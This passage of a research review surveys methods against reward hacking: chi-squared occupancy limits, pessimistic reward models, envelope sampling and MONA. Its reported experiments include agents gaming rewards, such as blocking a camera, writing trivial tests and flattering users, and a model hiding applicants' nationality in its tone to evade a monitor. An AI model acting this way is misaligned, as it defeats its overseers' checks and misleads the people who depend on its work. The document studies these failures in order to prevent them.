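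The last row is the researchers' own method, gradient regularisation, which penalises parameter settings where a small change would sharply change the reward. The reasoning is that similar answers should usually be of similar quality, so a narrow spike in the reward is probably the grader's mistake and training should favour a broad plateau. In a test with a learned reward model on general instructions, the largest model's answers beat reference answers 59.2% of the time with this method, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither.

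This method doesn't require the model to resemble a human or to stay near any base policy, and the experiments show no loss of ability. But it relies on the evaluator being right over broad regions, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could favour a broad plateau where the evaluator is wrong. Flattery may well be such a plateau, since people like it in many wordings.

### Limiting the situations an agent reaches

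*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) provides the best evidence that staying close to a base policy can protect against a faulty reward. The paper is about reward hacking, which is broader than approval hacking because it covers any proxy reward, including one a designer wrote by hand.

They define reward hacking in two steps. First, a reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Second, an agent trained on that proxy has hacked it if the agent earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars share a simulated road with human drivers, and the designers want short commutes. Average speed is a reasonable proxy, because faster traffic under ordinary driving usually means shorter commutes. But when the researchers trained the cars to maximise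 average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic sped up, and everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The definition is a little narrow for approval hacking. Wen and colleagues' models became more convincing while their accuracy barely changed. If accuracy is the true reward, those models did no worse than the base policy, so their behavior isn't hacking under this definition.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend two changes to the usual limit. The first is to compare how often two policies reach each combination of situation and action, which is called a policy's occupancy measure. The penalty in RLHF instead compares the actions the policies would take in the same situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the trained agent gives slightly less of it. Each dose looks close to what the base policy would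 give, but the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range. A limit on the situations reached can catch this even though a limit on doses misses it. The same applies to the adviser whose slightly slanted messages add up to a one-sided campaign. For a chatbot that gives only single replies, the two comparisons are identical.

The second change is to replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which is the average, over the trained policy's own behaviour, of

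π/π_base − 1

Chi-squared divergence rises in proportion to the ratio π/π_base, and KL divergence only with its logarithm.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of 99 and a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. A KL budget of 4.6 nats allows the one-in-a-million manipulation from the section on guarantees in up to 38% of answers, while a chi-squared budget of 99 allows it in at most 1%. If people use the manipulation only once in a billion answers, the chi-squared limit falls to 0.03%. The quantilizer itself is stricter than either budget and allows the one-in-a-million manipulation in at most 0.01% of answers.

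None of this helps much with flattery. If the base policy flatters 10% of the time, a model that always flatters has a chi-squared divergence from it of only 9. The poor protection against rare manipulation therefore comes from the KL penalty, and a better limit can largely correct it, but human-likeness limits in general protect poorly against flattery, at least when the humans flatter.

### A guarantee about true reward

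The chi-squared limit also comes with a guarantee, which has a short derivation. Measure the proxy and the true reward in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. If their correlation is r, then

proxy = r × true + √(1 − r²) × error

where the error is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy and has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training can find behaviour with a higher average error, but a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) limits that average to √χ², the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Rearranging gives

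true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Suppose r is 0.6 and the divergence is 1. A proxy gain of 0.95 standard deviations then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. A proxy gain of 0.7 does not guarantee any true gain, because the right-hand side is negative.

This needs neither light-tailed errors nor errors independent of the true reward, both of which *Catastrophic Goodhart* required for its positive result about the KL penalty. It also allows the proxy to be very wrong about actions that the base policy almost never takes. However, it doesn't ensure that training can find a policy with a high enough proxy gain. Because it concerns average true reward, a model could improve overall while flattering more. Someone also has to estimate r, which means judging the true quality of at least a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

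Laidlaw and colleagues tested the limits in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and diabetes treatment, and on a chatbot. The traffic base policy came from a common model of human driving. For the chatbot, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. The table gives the true reward in each setting, where higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | Chi-squared limit on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
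|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tried |

Optimisation without a limit was disastrous in all four settings. With the chi-squared limit on occupancy, the agents beat the base policy every time, but the limit reduced their ability much more in some settings than in others. In traffic and diabetes treatment, they achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic, where the proxy ignored the political damage from restrictions, they achieved only 11%.

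Most of the benefit over the usual penalty seems to come from comparing the situations reached. In the pandemic simulation, a KL limit on those situations gave the best result (−10.24), and the chatbot's scores under the two kinds of divergence are close enough that chance could explain the difference. The researchers report each method at its best strength, as measured by the true reward, which a developer normally couldn't see. They omitted the last column for the chatbot because enough optimisation could hack even the large reward model.

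Nobody can calculate occupancy exactly in a complex setting, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's. The network's job is close to Eva's in Christiano's imitation game, and the method has the same weakness, since the network could miss a difference.

### Reward models that doubt unfamiliar answers

Another approach is to remove the undeserved high scores that the AI would otherwise learn to pursue. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and it may badly overrate answers unlike any in that set. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a second round of training that corrects for this by making the reward model pessimistic.

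In each step of that round, best-of-N selection picks an answer that the current reward model scores highly. Training then lowers that answer's score relative to an ordinary answer's, while still requiring the reward model to predict the raters' recorded choices. An answer loses its advantage if it scored well only because the ratings don't cover answers of its kind, but one that the ratings support can keep its high score, because lowering it would make those predictions worse.

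The researchers tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with a billion parameters. Another language model compared each summary with one written by a person. The table gives the trained model's win rate in these comparisons and its KL divergence from the reference model.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2 nats) | 7.2% (192.6 nats) |
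| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6 nats) | 40.8% (114.0 nats) |

With the pessimistic reward model, the KL penalty was unnecessary and even did some harm. A KL budget of 10 nats would have excluded the best model in the table. That model's summaries may still have looked human, since a model that always returns the same ordinary summary would also diverge by many nats. Distance from the base policy is evidently a poor guide to whether an answer is bad.

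The advantage over ordinary practice was small, though, at 40.8% against 40.2%. It was larger when the task was to complete film reviews with positive sentiment, where the pessimistic method scored 98.3 and ordinary training with a KL penalty scored 91.8. Xu and colleagues used only small models and fixed datasets. Too much pessimism would also reduce ability, since it would mark down good but unfamiliar answers.

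Pessimism addresses gaps in the ratings but relies completely on the existing ratings. If raters consistently choose the answer that agrees with them, the reward model must still predict that choice, so the AI is still rewarded for agreeing.

### Checking the answers that training will find

If a judge has a systematic bias, experts have to correct it. Their labels are expensive, so it matters which answers they label. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows why the obvious approach of labelling a sample of the model's current answers can miss the bias, and proposes a method called envelope sampling.

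Their toy case has one good answer and K bad ones. The base policy gives a bad answer with a small probability ε, split equally among the K, and the judge wrongly scores every bad answer γ points above the good one. Suppose there are 100 bad answers, ε is 1% and γ is 1. The judge looks accurate on a typical sample because 99% of the base policy's answers are good, and the judge scores those correctly. But if a developer optimises against this judge with a strength of 10 (a β of 0.1 in the KL penalty), 99.6% of the trained model's answers are bad.

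Suppose an expert labels sampled answers, and the judge is corrected only on those. Each of the 100 bad answers appears once in 10,000 draws from the base policy, so finding them all takes about 52,000 labels on average. If the sampling method drew all 101 answers equally often, finding the bad ones would take about 520. Dandapanthula and colleagues proved that envelope sampling comes close to this when optimisation is strong, and that no other way of choosing answers can do much better.

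The envelope starts from all the rewards within a certain distance of the current judge. Training on each of them would produce a different model. For every possible answer, the envelope takes the highest probability that any of these models would give it, then scales these probabilities so they add up to one. (The cautious imitator takes the lowest instead.) One practical way to sample from the envelope is to train a model against the uncorrected judge, draw answers from it, and keep improbable answers more often than probable ones.

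One experiment applied this to sycophancy. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and it could give either the correct answer or the user's. Before optimisation, it was wrong 3.1% of the time. Optimising it with a judge that rewarded agreement raised the error rate to 37.7%. The rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on answers drawn from the original model, but it was 2.1% after the same number of labels on answers drawn from the envelope, lower than before optimisation. Labelling both answers to all 58 questions took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model.

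This test favoured the method in two ways. The researchers corrected the judge only on the answers they had labelled and then measured errors on the same questions, so the result doesn't show that the correction would carry over to new questions. The model also rarely agreed with the user at first. If it had agreed 40% of the time, an ordinary sample would have revealed the judge's bias almost immediately. Envelope sampling is most useful for rare failures, which are also those a KL penalty handles badly.

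In the second experiment, the correction did have to generalise. A small model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical appointments, and an AI auditor scored the notes for completeness. The auditor gave credit for vital signs such as blood pressure even if nobody had mentioned them in the appointment. Another language model rewrote the auditor's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and the researchers then trained the note-writer against the revised auditor.

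| Source of the eight notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Original model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Eight well-chosen notes were enough to stop the note-writer from inventing vital signs, but quality barely improved. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the labels and quality scores instead of physicians, so the experiment shows agreement with a stronger model, which might share some of the note-writer's tendencies.

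Envelope sampling is a way to use a labelling budget. It doesn't replace the KL penalty, because the theory assumes that developers still train with one. It mainly requires more labour and an additional round of sampling or training, and no loss of ability appeared in either experiment. It depends heavily on someone judging individual answers correctly. Unlike the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed, it doesn't need a flattery detector, because the labels can expose any error the experts recognise.

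### Rewarding each step by foresight

Experts may be unable to recognise an exploit that takes several steps, each of which looks harmless. *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a training method for this case. The paper objects to KL limits because the distance they measure has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise.

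Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for everything that follows, so it favours the action with the highest

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term with a judgement that the overseer makes without seeing what happens:

reward now + the overseer's estimate of how useful this step will be

An agent can still learn the early steps of a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why they would help. If a step prepares an exploit that the overseer doesn't foresee, the later reward from the exploit never reinforces that step, so the overseer doesn't have to detect the exploit. This method is close to Christiano's original idea of approving actions instead of outcomes, and the paper cites his work as an earlier version of its approach.

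The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which bad programs could pass. Under MONA, the later reward for passing didn't influence how the model wrote the tests. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on thorough tests that the model hadn't seen.

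The second setting involved loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and finances predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an identical English applicant's finances with suspicion. A human clerk could have written either summary, so a check on human-likeness would probably have passed both. Under MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.

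The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points for every other step. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the agent is meant to score only once. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Under ordinary training, it hacked the reward in this way 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. Under MONA, it never hacked the reward and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Blocking the camera slightly lowers the agent's immediate reward and earns an extra point only later, which MONA doesn't count.

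The overseer must not base its approval on results. The hidden signals came back when the researchers based their approval of each loan summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. This happened because summaries that revealed nationality led to better decisions.

### What shorter planning costs

MONA rules out good strategies that the overseer can't understand, along with bad ones. The researchers' example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer using foresight would have discouraged it. MONA can still do better than imitation. If the approval for each action equals the reward that a human expert would go on to earn after it, the agent does at least as well as the expert by that measure, because it improves on the expert one step at a time. Because MONA makes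 agents less capable, the researchers didn't recommend it for the systems of 2025 and meant it for much more capable ones.

Shorter planning also doesn't prevent exploits that fit in a single step, such as sycophancy, which *MONA* gives as an example. Most of the failures in earlier sections are single-step exploits, including the invented quotations and the chatbot's encouragement to take heroin. The agent still gains from making its present action look more useful than it is, and letting it explain its actions to the overseer can make this easier. *MONA* advises developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, but a persuasive essay may be too large a step for an overseer who reads it in ninety seconds.

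The results also depend on an overseer with good foresight. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already did the intended task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the 91.5% and 0% figures from the researchers' released data, without repeating the training. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one made of two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that the agent would do the intended task, and the other estimated the probability that it would hack the reward. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

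In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of the configurations had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of hacking may mean only that the agent had hardly learned anything. Longer training could bring back the ability, the hacking or both. One of the learned overseer's classifiers had also learned from examples of the hack, an advantage that MONA isn't supposed to need. A harder test would use an overseer that has never seen the exploit and has to judge each step by whether it seems useful.
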